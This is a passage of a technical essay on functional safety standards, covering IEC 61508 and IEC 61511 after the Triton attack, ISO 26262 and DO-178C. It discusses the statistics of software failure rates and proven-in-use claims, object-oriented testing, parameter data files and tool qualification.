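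The intrusion set off an automatic emergency shutdown. The malware was apparently meant to prevent such shutdowns, so the attackers probably made a mistake. The safety controllers did what they should do when something is wrong, but this is weak evidence of how they would cope with a more careful intruder. CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, lists victims in North America as well as the Middle East. The FBI warned in March 2022 that the institute was still targeting energy companies.

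Triton came a year after the process industry's own standard made security assessments compulsory, and in the same year the IEC asked its national committees what to change in IEC 61508. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends a threat analysis only if an attack is "reasonably foreseeable", and after two public attacks on protection systems, a refinery operator would find it hard to argue that another one is not.

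### Process plants, cars and aircraft

IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Its second edition (2016) turned the recommendation into a requirement, stating that a security risk assessment "shall be carried out". Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) calls this the most notable change for process safety. The assessment must list the devices it covers, the threats to them, the possible consequences and how likely these are, and any further risk reduction required. However, the calculations in a safety analysis cannot supply this likelihood for a deliberate act.

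Derbyshire objected that the new edition required companies to identify threats without specifying what to do in later stages of the system's life. This is only partly fair, because another clause requires the design to have "the necessary resilience" against the risks identified, and others restrict who can change the program or override a sensor reading.

These rules still lack detail. The book chapter on the two standards notes that IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. It concludes that neither standard would eliminate the weaknesses that Chatham House found. In 2017, HSE published guidance on cybersecurity in industrial control systems, with specific advice for particular kinds of device.

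Car makers put most of their work on deliberate attack in a separate standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 lists "references to cyber security" among its main changes. It requires companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity teams in contact and includes an informative annex on how the two kinds of work affect each other. Methods for dealing with attackers came in 2021 with ISO/SAE 21434, a joint ISO and SAE standard.

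ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers rate how feasible an attack is, which avoids the problem of estimating a probability. In one approach it offers, the rating depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm, which can be an injury, a financial loss or a loss of privacy.

Aviation had separated safety and security even earlier. In 2008 the FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 787 because its design allowed connections between passengers' networks and the aircraft's own systems. RTCA published DO-326, a process for showing that an aircraft is secure enough to fly, in December 2010 and revised it in 2014. Companion documents cover methods (DO-356) and security in service (DO-355). DO-178C, which came out a year after DO-326, left protection against attackers to these documents.

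### Inside the safety standard or beside it

The IEC's 2017 request for feedback on IEC 61508 drew more than 250 comments, some of which complained that the standard treated cybersecurity inadequately. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) describes two incompatible proposals among the experts revising the standard.

Ladkin, one of those experts, wanted to make the security analysis mandatory and to require companies to write and fulfil security requirements for whatever vulnerabilities they found. He did not want IEC 61508 to explain how, because other standards already did. The opposing proposal was to remove cybersecurity from the standard entirely. Its supporters compared cybersecurity to electrical safety, which IEC 61508 leaves to dedicated standards.

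Security specialists have different training from safety engineers, and their methods have to change as fast as the attackers' do. The two kinds of work can also conflict. A security team wants to install a software update as soon as possible, but any change to a safety system requires a new check of its effects. A password that keeps intruders out may also delay an operator in an emergency.

But an electric shock from a controller usually leaves the shutdown function intact, while an attacker may disable that function. A safety analysis that ignores attackers can therefore misjudge how dependable the function is.

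The IEC's guidance on using the safety and security standards together, IEC TR 63069, came out in May 2019. It recommends that engineers evaluate safety functions "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". This lets the safety team go on calculating with random failures while the security team deals with attackers. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, objected that the evaluation then assumes what is in doubt. He also counted about 60 terms with more than one definition across the two sets of standards. The definitions differ noticeably for about half of these terms, so the two teams can use the same word and mean different things.

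The final text of the third edition keeps malicious acts in the hazard and risk analysis, despite a proposal to remove them. But it sets no security requirements after that stage, which appears to rule out Ladkin's demand that companies specify and fulfil them. The machinery standard IEC 62061 also keeps security separate. It excludes specific security measures and refers readers to another document (IEC, 2021).

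## Failure rates for software

The calculations that cannot account for attacks also have trouble with software in ordinary use. IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for every safety function, whether a relay or a program carries it out. Records of wear show whether a relay meets its target, but nobody has found a practical way to show in advance that a program meets the strictest targets. The early text did not make this clear, and many users came to treat a SIL as a measurement of their software.

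### The number behind each SIL

The standard has one scale for functions used on demand, such as the shutdown valve, and another for functions that control something all the time, such as the speed of a machine. Functions of the second kind can cause harm as soon as they fail, so their target is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Chance of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
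|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The limit for a single system is one failure in 100,000 demands or, where failures are measured by the hour, one in a billion hours. In a note, the IEC concedes that simple systems might do better, but it considers these limits the best that complex ones can achieve "at the present time". The 1998 text called the hourly figure a probability, and the 2010 text calls it an average frequency.

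For hardware, engineers can work out where a function falls in the table. Suppose records show that a type of valve sticks about once in 100 years, and staff test each valve once a year. A stuck valve goes undetected for half a year on average, so at any moment about one valve in 200 is stuck. If the sensor and controller always work, the shutdown fails on about one demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve that rate.

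This calculation does not work for a program whose pressure limit is set at 100 bar instead of 10. Yearly tests do not restore the program to working order, and records from other plants using it do not reveal the error until the pressure in one of them rises above 10 bar.

### What a failure rate means for a program

Some engineers conclude that software cannot have a failure rate. Schäbe and Braband (2015) argue in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that "software does not fail, only physical systems can fail", meaning that the concept of failure applies only when hardware is running the program.

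Once a program is running, chance determines which inputs it receives and therefore when it fails. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Jensen (2015) quotes a message in which Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University London, accepts that a program always fails when the same circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will recur. If a program miscalculates only when two sensors report at the same instant, and this happens in one plant about once in 1,000 years, the program fails there about once in 1,000 years. In a busier plant it may fail every month. The failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular place, and a supplier cannot state one rate that applies everywhere.

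### Proof by testing

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r times per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below r, testers must run the program for so long that one with rate r would have only a 1% chance of getting through without a failure. For a confidence C, the failure-free time they need is

t = −ln(1 − C) / r

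The number of failure-free hours needed to show, with confidence C, that a failure rate is below a given limit is −ln(1 − C) divided by that limit. The value of −ln(1 − C) is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and about 3 for 95%. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours with 99% confidence therefore takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine. The formula also works for demands, and for runs of an AI model as well as runs of a shutdown program. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

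*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists, for each of the four SILs, the failure-free experience needed to show with 99% confidence that a function reaches at least that level.

| SIL | Demands | Hours | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 460,000 | 53 |
| 2 | 460 | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 46 million | 5,250 |
| 4 | 46,000 | 460 million | 52,500 |

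Testers can reach these numbers for functions used on demand if they can simulate a demand in seconds or minutes. For continuous functions, they cannot reach them before a product goes on sale, except perhaps at SIL 1. If the program fails once and nobody changes it, the same claim takes 6.6/r hours instead of 4.6/r. If the programmers correct the fault, they have a new program and must start counting the hours again.

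The formula also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. Each run must start from the same state, so that earlier runs cannot affect it. The chance of failure must stay constant. Future inputs must have the same values and frequencies as the test inputs, and somebody must notice every failure.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that counts its own runs and fails on run 65,536, when the counter overflows. The 65,535 correct runs before that would be more than enough evidence for SIL 4. Another of their imagined programs cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. One copy's history would not support even SIL 1, but 1,000 copies would collect 35 million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 2, before all failing on the same day.

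Ladkin (2022) answered in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that neither program meets the conditions for using the formula. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, like tosses of one coin. The counter carries information from one run to the next, and the date is an input that the test never varied. A reactor shutdown device that clears its memory after every use avoids the first problem.

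He is right about the mathematics, but users must recognise such conditions before the program fails, which can be hard. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### The 1993 papers and what followed

Two papers in 1993 examined whether any other evidence could shorten the test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, used an aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of software that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

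Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from the faults that testers have already found and repaired. They fitted one to data from six experimental programs. To reach the target failure rate, testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years per program just to find the last fault that had to be repaired.

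A third hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. This works for hardware because separate parts mostly wear out independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

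A moderate amount of testing can fail to reveal that software versions tend to fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate about one joint failure in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic.

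Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. They thought such systems were unusual among those that control equipment in real time, though a plant's emergency shutdown system is similar.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They showed that someone who has no prior opinion of a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should believe there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or have other strong reasons to trust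 it.

The most obvious other reason to trust a program is that its developers used a good method. Littlewood and Strigini treated each earlier project that used the method as a trial. If all n projects met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will miss its target. Even this estimate is generous, since few organisations know whether their past products met a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

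Repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. In the records of one command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap, fast computers can run far more simulated tests than before. The accuracy of the tests is then often the main constraint, because a simulator may not behave like the plant and the program that checks the answers may be wrong. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

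They mainly reconsidered what good development practice can show. A careful process is weak evidence that a program fails once in a billion hours rather than once in a million, but it does provide evidence about whether the program contains any dangerous fault at all. A program without such a fault never fails dangerously, however long it runs. By the 1993 paper's estimate, a failure rate of one in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Being 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault would also limit that chance to 10%. The two claims differ in other ways, since a program that does have a dangerous fault may fail in its first month and then again.

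Later work has concentrated on combining such beliefs with test results without overstating either. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs about a program that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that it has no faults. The method then reports the worst result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. These methods make modest claims safer to rely on, but they do not replace the missing billion hours of testing.

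### How a SIL came to look like a measurement

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily. Software that carries out a safety function takes on the function's safety integrity level (SIL) and, by implication, a share of the numerical target. But as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software is that reliable. Instead, it recommends development methods, with more of them at higher SILs. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated the reliability to an assessor's satisfaction.

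A reader who knows only the definition of a SIL can easily conclude that SIL 3 software fails less than once in 10 million hours. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a text on protecting large machines, defines a SIL as the probability of performing the safety function, but also correctly explains that nobody can directly measure the probability that software will fail. An engineer who remembers only the definition may enter the software's SIL in a calculation next to a valve's failure rate, even though the valve's rate came from records and the software's SIL came from a list of recommended methods.

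Specialists have not settled what following the IEC 61508 methods for a given SIL shows about the dependability of the resulting software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on this.

### Systematic capability

The IEC tried to correct the misreading in 2010, when it stated in the introduction to the second edition that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". But the same sentence allows users to claim that a function has achieved its numerical target if they have met all the requirements. This is a sensible rule for deciding when a company has done enough, but it still lets the company claim a number it has not measured.

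The second change was the term systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 3 rating means that a sensor's developers did enough to prevent design mistakes for engineers to use it in a SIL 3 function, provided they follow its safety manual. The rating alone does not make the function SIL 3, because that also depends on the hardware's failure rate and the other parts of the chain. A note in the definitions of the 2010 edition adds that a SIL is not a property of a component, but suppliers still advertise "SIL 3" sensors.

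If two elements both have a systematic capability of SC 2 and are sufficiently independent, engineers may treat the pair as SC 3. They may gain only one step, however many elements they add, whereas each extra hardware channel can reduce the calculated failure rate by a large factor. The one-step limit reflects Knight and Leveson's finding, from 27 programs, that different designs share some of their mistakes.

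Sixteen years later, the committee is still clarifying the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element has achieved. Genorma lists this clarification among the main changes in the third edition of Part 1, and again in its abstracts for Part 2 and for Part 3, on software (*IEC 61508-3 ED3*). The repetition suggests that readers did not understand "systematic capability" when it was first introduced.

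### Proven in use

Developers can also demonstrate a systematic capability through operating history. In his slides *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, which share a title with his paper with Littlewood, Ladkin (2016) explains why companies want to do this. Many have old equipment that works very well, but they built it when standards required less documentation. New customers want compliance with IEC 61508, and the companies cannot honestly write the missing documents after the fact.

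Ladkin asks his audience to imagine riding in a mine lift. In one case, the engineer says that the safety software has run for fifteen years without failing. In the other, the company had software with the same record but lacked the documents, so it rewrote everything. The new program is perfectly documented, and this is its first trip. Most people would choose the old software, and rightly. But under the formula, fifteen years on a single lift, or about 131,000 hours, is too little for SIL 1 in continuous use.

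According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the route requires exactly the same software binary and processor as in the recorded use, and IEC 61508 expects a long history, such as a year or more. ISO 26262 has its own criteria in Part 8. In 2010 the IEC gave field experience a larger role for hardware. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* explains that under the new Route 2H, designers with enough redundancy and good failure data from users no longer have to show that a set share of failures is harmless or detected.

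For software, the guidance was in Annex D of Part 7, which is informative and consists largely of a table of the failure-free demands or hours needed for each SIL. Its figures are ten times those in the table above because they are based on the better end of each SIL's range rather than the worse. These more cautious figures do not help if the conditions for using them do not hold. Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood about developers who simply wanted to "put in the numbers" and conclude that their software was good for SIL 2, 3 or 4.

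One typical client wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has 100 million failure-free hours for it, twice what the formula requires. But the system's behaviour at any moment may depend on everything that has happened since start-up, so one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its exact sequence of inputs will almost certainly never recur. The Linux kernel does not even start from a fixed state, because it uses leftover memory contents to generate random numbers.

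Annex D recommended its approach particularly for operating systems, compilers and similar software. Ladkin called that sentence "woefully misleading" and said that the annex had not changed in nearly twenty years. In *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, a mailing-list message from February 2015, he explained why the committee could not just delete the annex. He said that people would go on plugging in numbers without it, and that removing something that had been in a standard for 17 years would be a political task beyond him.

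The IEC replaced the guidance in stages. In 2016 it published IEC TS 61508-3-1, a separate set of requirements for software proven in use. According to Genorma, the third edition moves these requirements into the main text of Part 3 and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples.

Extending the route to the highest levels is bold because reliable records are hard to keep, even for a mass-produced device. Ten thousand controllers could accumulate the 46 million hours for SIL 3 in about six months, but someone has to notice and report every failure, including those masked by another fault, and the software has to stay unchanged throughout. Security updates alone make that last condition hard to meet.

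### Aircraft software without a number

RTCA avoided the problem by not giving software a failure rate. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers add up hardware failure rates to show that a design meets this limit. Software enters the assessment only through its level. DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the methods available when RTCA wrote it did not give trustworthy results.

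This prevents the misreading that IEC 61508 invited, since nobody can mistake level A for a number. It also leaves the calculation without a failure rate for the software. Littlewood suggested in 2015 that RTCA's wording could be taken to mean that the industry could measure software reliability but chose not to because it knew the results would fall far short.

Software in commercial aircraft has a very good service record. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service and found no accident that destroyed a passenger aircraft because software developed under DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. The 737 MAX crashes are not exceptions, since the software did what its requirements specified. From Boeing's accident statistics, Littlewood estimated that the critical computer systems of aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had failed about once in 100 million hours. But that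 estimate came from hundreds of millions of hours of passenger flight, and regulators must approve a new type before it has carried any passengers. Littlewood mentioned hearing a regulator say that it might be best not to fly on a new type until it had flown a few million hours without failure.

### The argument over statistics

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that testing before a system enters service can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Daniels and Tudor cite the 1993 papers on this point, and Littlewood and Strigini (2022) agree in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. The two sides disagree about whether statistics are still worth using for less demanding targets.

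The case against failure rates for software rests mainly on their misuse. Ladkin, who supports statistical evaluation, lists three reasons that aerospace engineers give for avoiding it, and accepts them all. Precise enough records mostly do not exist, the assumptions are impractically exact, and the reasoning is easy to abuse. Ariane 5 is the standard warning. The rocket reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but one input took values it had never had there, the software failed, and the rocket was lost. Jensen adds that failures in combat are often irregular and depend on one another and on an enemy's actions, so it is misleading to treat them as random. The same objection applies to failures caused by intruders in a refinery.

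Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, with testing as support. They report a trial on automotive software in which people looked for 48 planted errors by human review, with a commercial tool, and with a formal tool made by Tudor's company. All three approaches found all 48, but the formal tool was 60 to 80% faster and also found one unplanted error. The trial is evidence that proof saves time, but it gives little indication of how often the finished software will fail. Proof also cannot detect an unsafe specification, and Daniels and Tudor consider specifications the weak point in avionics.

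The best evidence that statistical testing works for software comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based primary protection system was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000 because a hard-wired secondary system backed it up. Assessors eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the system met this target. Conditions were favourable because reactors rarely need emergency shutdowns and engineers have good reasons to treat each demand as independent of the last. Many industrial protection systems are similar, and demonstrating SIL 1 to SIL 3 for them takes no more than a few thousand simulated demands.

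Littlewood and Strigini also point out that defending DO-178 by its safety record is a loose statistical argument. Making it properly would require showing that most systems achieved the target and that following DO-178 was the reason, even though backup systems and pilots also prevent accidents. Refusing to calculate leaves the uncertainty about the next aircraft in place and makes it easier to claim that a system is safe because its developers followed good practice.

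A reasonable rule is therefore to require statistical evidence where the target is modest and the software starts afresh on each demand, and to reject such evidence where a developer offers only accumulated hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that standards are unlikely to make statistical methods compulsory because they do not suit every program, but that omitting them where they are suitable may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

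Aviation is starting to address the proven-in-use question too. RTCA and EUROCAE have directed a joint committee to write guidance on using service history, off-the-shelf products and open-source code in airborne systems.

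## Development methods, data and chips that came later

The joint committee is now writing guidance on off-the-shelf and open-source code for aircraft, which the early standards hardly considered. Their drafters mostly had in mind source code that one firm wrote by hand for a simple processor. They seldom stated this assumption, and the IEC even claimed that its framework could "cater for future developments", but the assumption affected what developers had to check.

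DO-178B let developers choose their programming language and method, though its objectives suited some choices better than others. Hayhurst and Holloway of NASA point out in *Considering Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Applications* that RTCA wrote the objectives largely with structured programming in mind, in which a program is a hierarchy of routines that each do one job. Brosgol and Comar (2010) add in *DO-178C* that the emphasis on tracing every line of code to a requirement implied a traditional build, in which developers compile the whole program before it runs.

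Elliott (2011), a Boeing engineer, explains in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* that DO-178B also focused on custom-built software. Elliott gives the example of a ready-made stack component with three operations: add an item, remove the top one, and look at the top one without removing it. If a program never uses the third operation, that operation is dead code under DO-178B, and the standard's remedy is to remove it. A firm that buys a proven component may therefore have to cut parts out of it.

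DO-178C requires developers who use suppliers to plan how to oversee them, which DO-178B did not, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers. At level D, developers no longer have to supply source code or detailed design data. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that this change makes it easier to use commercial software whose vendor keeps the source code private.

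### One call, several routines

Object-oriented programming groups data with the routines that work on it. A programmer can define a class, such as a speed controller, and then a second class that inherits the first one's routines and replaces some of them. The rest of the program can use either kind of controller without checking which one it has.

Elliott gives an example of how this can go wrong. Part of a program raises the speed from zero to 10 metres per second, then divides the remaining 100 metres by the speed. With the ordinary controller, the answer is 10 seconds. Another programmer later adds an automatic controller, which takes a desired speed and manages the rest itself. Its users are not supposed to adjust the speed directly, so the programmer leaves the routine for raising it empty. If the old code is then given an automatic controller, the speed stays at zero and the division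 fails.

Tests can run every line of this program without revealing the fault. One test runs the calculation with the ordinary controller, another gives the automatic controller a desired speed, and a third confirms that the automatic controller's empty routine does nothing. All three pass, but none runs the calculation with the automatic controller.

In structured code, the programmer would have written the choice between the two controllers as separate branches, and a test of every line would have had to run both. In object-oriented code, a single call hides the choice. *Issues Concerning the Structural Coverage of Object-Oriented Software* (Chilenski, Timberlake and Masalskis, 2002), a Boeing study for the FAA, describes how the compilers it examined handle such a call. For each class, the compiler builds a table of the addresses of its routines, and every object carries a pointer to its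 class's table. When the program reaches the call, it follows the pointer and runs the routine whose address it finds in the table.

Chilenski and colleagues considered three rules for testing calls that can reach more than one routine. The weakest requires running each call once, whichever routine it reaches, and the strictest requires running each call with every routine it could reach. For levels A to C, they recommended a rule in between, under which tests must run every call at least once and use every entry in every table at least once. Even this rule could miss Elliott's fault, because one test can cover the empty routine's table entry while another, with the ordinary controller, covers the call.

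The strictest rule would catch the fault, but it requires many more tests. Electronic Design's *Object Orientation in Embedded Critical Systems* (2012) compares the two approaches for an aircraft with several kinds of sensor, each with its own calibration routine. With N kinds of sensor and C calls for calibration in the program, testing each routine once takes N tests, and testing every routine at every call takes N × C. For four kinds of sensor and 50 calls, the first approach takes 4 tests and the second takes 200.

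A design rule can reduce the number of tests. The Liskov substitution principle, which Barbara Liskov proposed in 1987, requires that anything provable about objects of a class also hold for objects of the classes derived from it. A replacement routine therefore may not require more than the original or guarantee less. If the general routine for calibrating a sensor works at any time, the version for pressure sensors may not require the aircraft doors to be closed first. Elliott's automatic controller breaks the rule because the original routine guarantees a speed above zero after an increase and the controller's version does not.

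Ordinary tests often miss such violations because they check each class against its own requirements. AdaCore's *Ensure Local Type Consistency (OOP07)*, a coding guideline from a company that sells programming tools, gives the example of a square class that inherits from a rectangle class. Setting a rectangle's width leaves its height unchanged, but setting a square's width changes both. The square meets its own requirements, yet code written for rectangles will get wrong results from it. Running the rectangle's tests on the square would show the mismatch.

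### From workshops to a supplement

Avionics firms wanted to use object-oriented programming because they build families of similar products over many years and hoped to reuse code. DO-178B did not mention object-oriented programming, so each project that sought approval had to write its own papers answering the regulators' concerns. In September 2001, NASA opened a website to collect such concerns on behalf of the FAA and received 96. The two agencies held public workshops in April 2002 and March 2003.

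At the second workshop, one session asked whether firms should use object-oriented programming at all and produced 51 questions. Some participants argued that DO-178B was already sufficient and worried that a handbook for one method would lead to a handbook for every method. Others, including some regulators, wanted the extra guidance. Safety analysis was difficult because engineers usually check whether each function of a system is correct and safe, while an object-oriented program may spread one function over many classes. Hayhurst and Holloway found little evidence for the claimed benefits, since few studies had compared object-oriented with structured programming, and two that did found structured methods easier to apply or understand.

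The workshops led to the FAA's *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), and a draft from January 2004 carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The group writing the object-oriented supplement to DO-178C first planned to correct and expand the handbook. Elliott reports that this caused so much discord that the group made little progress in two years. It then brought in new people, abandoned the handbook and rebuilt the text on type theory, the branch of computer science behind the substitution principle. The full committee accepted the main text in October 2009, and RTCA published it as DO-332 in December 2011.

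DO-332 adds two objectives to those of DO-178C, according to LDRA, another toolmaker. For one of them, developers must verify that every substitution of one class for another is safe. Brosgol and Comar list the three methods in the 2010 draft:

- prove mathematically that the substitution is safe;
- run all the parent class's tests on the new class;
- at each call, test every routine the call could reach.

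The committee considered it excessive to require the substitution principle throughout a program. Developers need to show that it holds only where a substitution can happen, because a class that violates the principle does no harm at a call that can never receive it. This makes the work manageable, but the analysis of which classes can reach which call must be right, and developers have to repeat it when they add a class.

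### Models and proofs

RTCA published two more supplements on the same day, DO-331 on model-based development and DO-333 on formal methods. In model-based development, a tool can generate both code and tests from the engineers' model. If the model is the only statement of what the software should do and it contains the wrong pressure limit, the generated tests will check for that wrong limit too. DO-331 therefore calls for requirements above the model, which engineers use to derive the model and can check it against. It also extends DO-178's tracing rules for source code to design models.

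DO-178B treated testing as the normal way to verify software, so developers who used formal methods to prove properties of a program had no settled way to count those proofs toward certification. Under DO-333, proof can replace some tests if the method is sound, meaning that it never confirms a property that might not hold. It may still raise false alarms, which take time to investigate but do not hide faults. Developers must also show that the compiled program keeps the properties they proved for the source code, and they must still test on the real hardware, because a proof about source code does not cover the processor.

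### Data that changes behaviour

Some object-oriented languages raised the question of what counts as code. A Java compiler, for example, usually produces instructions for a virtual machine, a program that reads them as data and carries them out. Brosgol and Comar note that DO-178's objectives generally apply to code and not to data, so a developer might have argued that they did not apply to the Java program at all. DO-332 rules out this argument by requiring developers to verify as executable code any data that a virtual machine carries out as instructions.

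Ordinary tables of settings cause a similar problem. Suppose the pressure vessel's controller reads its limit from a separate file, so that the manufacturer can sell the same program for vessels of different strengths, and someone enters 100 instead of 10. Every line of the program still matches its requirements, and tests with a correct file pass. Coverage measures don't reveal the error either, because they count the lines and decisions that tests have run, and a file of numbers has neither. If the manufacturer later changes only the file, the program is unchanged, so nobody has an obvious reason to test it again.

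Aircraft have many such files, partly because of integrated modular avionics. In these systems, one computer runs several functions that used to have separate hardware, and configuration tables set up that computer. Before 2011, regulators dealt with the tables through review papers for individual projects.

DO-178C calls such a set of values a parameter data item. Engineers must write requirements for the item's structure, each element's attributes (such as its allowed range) and, where applicable, each element's value. For the vessel, the requirements might specify a single number in bar, with an allowed range of 5 to 20 and a value of 10. Engineers must also assign the item its own software level, and identify and archive each file as they do the program.

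Developers may then check the file separately from the program, so a new file does not require retesting everything. They must first show that the program works for every value the requirements allow and can handle files whose structure or attributes are wrong. Two new objectives also require them to show that the file is correct, including its particular values and not just their ranges, and that their checks covered all of it. A limit of 15 bar would pass a range check but fail a comparison with the required value of 10 bar.

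A wrong requirement can still get through, as elsewhere in DO-178, but the file now has a requirement that someone can review. The FAA tells its engineers to expect significant changes in how they evaluate projects with such files.

The IEC has done something similar, but more slowly. The third edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 has an annex on data-driven systems, which Genorma lists separately from the guidance on configuring software with data.

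### Tools that write or check code

Modern aircraft software projects depend on programs that don't run on the aircraft. A code generator may insert an error, and a program that checks code may miss one. DO-178 requires developers to show that such a tool can be trusted, a process called qualification, if they use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody checks its output by other means. A compiler usually needs no qualification because developers test the program it produces.

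DO-178B divided tools into development tools and verification tools. Development tools had to meet the same objectives as the software they helped to make. Pothon explains that these objectives were often irrelevant, because a code generator that runs out of memory on an office computer stops and someone restarts it, whereas the same fault in flight could be dangerous. The rules for verification tools were light, even if a developer relied on a tool's results to skip several other checks.

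DO-178C replaced the categories with three criteria. The criteria and the software level together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies, with TQL-1 the most demanding.

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other work | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
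| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle criterion is new. If a developer uses an analysis tool, instead of human review, to search source code for possible errors, the tool needs only TQL-5. If the developer also relies on the results to remove defensive code, which handles values that should never occur, a level A project needs TQL-4, because the developer is removing one safeguard out of confidence in another. At TQL-4, the tool's documents must describe all its functions and some of its design, and somebody must verify that it meets its requirements. If the toolmaker cannot supply this evidence, the developer may still use the tool at TQL-5 but must keep the defensive code.

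The detailed rules for qualifying software tools are in DO-330, a separate document that RTCA wrote for use outside aviation as well. Under DO-178C, developers also assess the known faults of their tools, including compilers. The IEC is adding requirements for software support tools in an annex to the third edition of IEC 61508 Part 3.

### Custom chips

Hammerschmidt notes in *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* that the IEC also aimed IEC 61508 at bespoke systems rather than mass-produced chips sold on the open market. A company that builds a shutdown system for one refinery knows the hazard and the required SIL, but a chip manufacturer may sell the same part for lifts, boilers and robots, and has to guess what its customers need. ISO 26262 lets such a supplier develop a component against assumed requirements, which the car maker must later compare with the real ones.

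Chips also make it harder to separate random from systematic failure. Engineers design a custom circuit largely by writing code in a hardware description language, which tools convert into a layout of transistors. A mistake in the code is a systematic fault shared by every copy of the chip.

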